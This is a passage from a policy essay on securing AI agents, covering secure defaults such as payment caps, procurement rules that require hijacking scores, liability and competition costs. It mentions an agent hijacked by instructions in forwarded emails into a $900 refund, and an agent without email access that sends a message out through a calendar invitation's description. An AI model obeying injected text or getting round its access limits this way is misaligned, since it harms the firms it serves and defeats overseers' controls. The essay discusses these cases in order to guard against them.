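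Secure default settings would help even firms that never test their products or read a supplier's notices. Programmers in a hurry copy the supplier's sample code, so if the sample payment tool accepts any amount, many products will too. A supplier's development kit could block a payment tool until the developer has set a maximum amount and listed the permitted recipients. Limits make a better default than approval prompts, which people learn to click through (Anthropic calls this "consent fatigue"). Anthropic also asks NIST to describe secure defaults for toolmakers, which is a good idea, though hard to reconcile with Anthropic's doubts about product standards.

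The government can ask for all three when it buys models. Agencies use some of the same models as small firms, so a contract could require the supplier to publish hijacking scores, announce changes and report serious known flaws to every customer. If the contract doesn't specify "every customer", the supplier could brief the agency privately and tell the refund firm nothing. This approach needs no new regulator, though a supplier that sells nothing to the government can ignore it.

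Liability is harder to design, but one common approach puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For the $900 refund, that is the refund firm, which could have capped the payment in an afternoon. But if the supplier knew that its new version followed instructions in forwarded emails and told nobody, it makes more sense to hold the supplier liable.

In other cases, nobody is obviously at fault. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to email but gets a message out by editing the description of a calendar invitation, even though nobody attacked it and nothing broke. Perplexity adds that when several agents pass work between them, it can be hard to trace who caused the harm. A broad liability rule would therefore produce long lawsuits, which a firm of ten can't afford even if it wins. A narrow rule would be more useful. It could make suppliers liable for false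 claims about security and for hiding serious flaws, and stop them from excluding this liability in their standard terms, which small customers have little power to negotiate.

### Prices, open models and competition

Any duty on suppliers costs money, and customers will pay part of it. Suppose testing and reporting cost $2 million a year. For a supplier with $10 billion in annual sales, that is 0.02% of sales, and passing on the whole amount would add ten cents to a $500 monthly bill. For a supplier with $20 million in sales, it is 10%, which would add $50. The refund firm would hardly notice an extra ten cents, but an extra $50 might lead it to leave a small supplier for a large one.

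AEI, a free-market think tank, makes this argument about government vetting of models in general, warning that it could protect established companies from competition. The risk is real for mandatory licenses, but smaller for scores if the government pays for the tests. If CAISI tested a new supplier's model for free, the supplier could show customers the results, which might help it compete with better-known companies.

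Downloadable models need different rules. A legal duty to repair copies that other people hold would amount to a ban on releasing weights. American developers might then stop releasing them, while firms kept downloading models from abroad. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Public testing avoids most of this difficulty, and it is reasonable to ask developers to publish known faults and say which version fixes them. A firm that sees a poor score could still choose the model for its price or privacy and put tighter limits on it.

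Secure defaults, unlike scores, could reduce competition. If the refund firm's payment limits exist only inside one supplier's kit, the firm would have to rebuild them to switch models, and it may stay with a worse or more expensive model to avoid the work. Suppliers should publish such limits as ordinary code that runs with any model. NIST could help by recommending a supplier's design only if the supplier does this.
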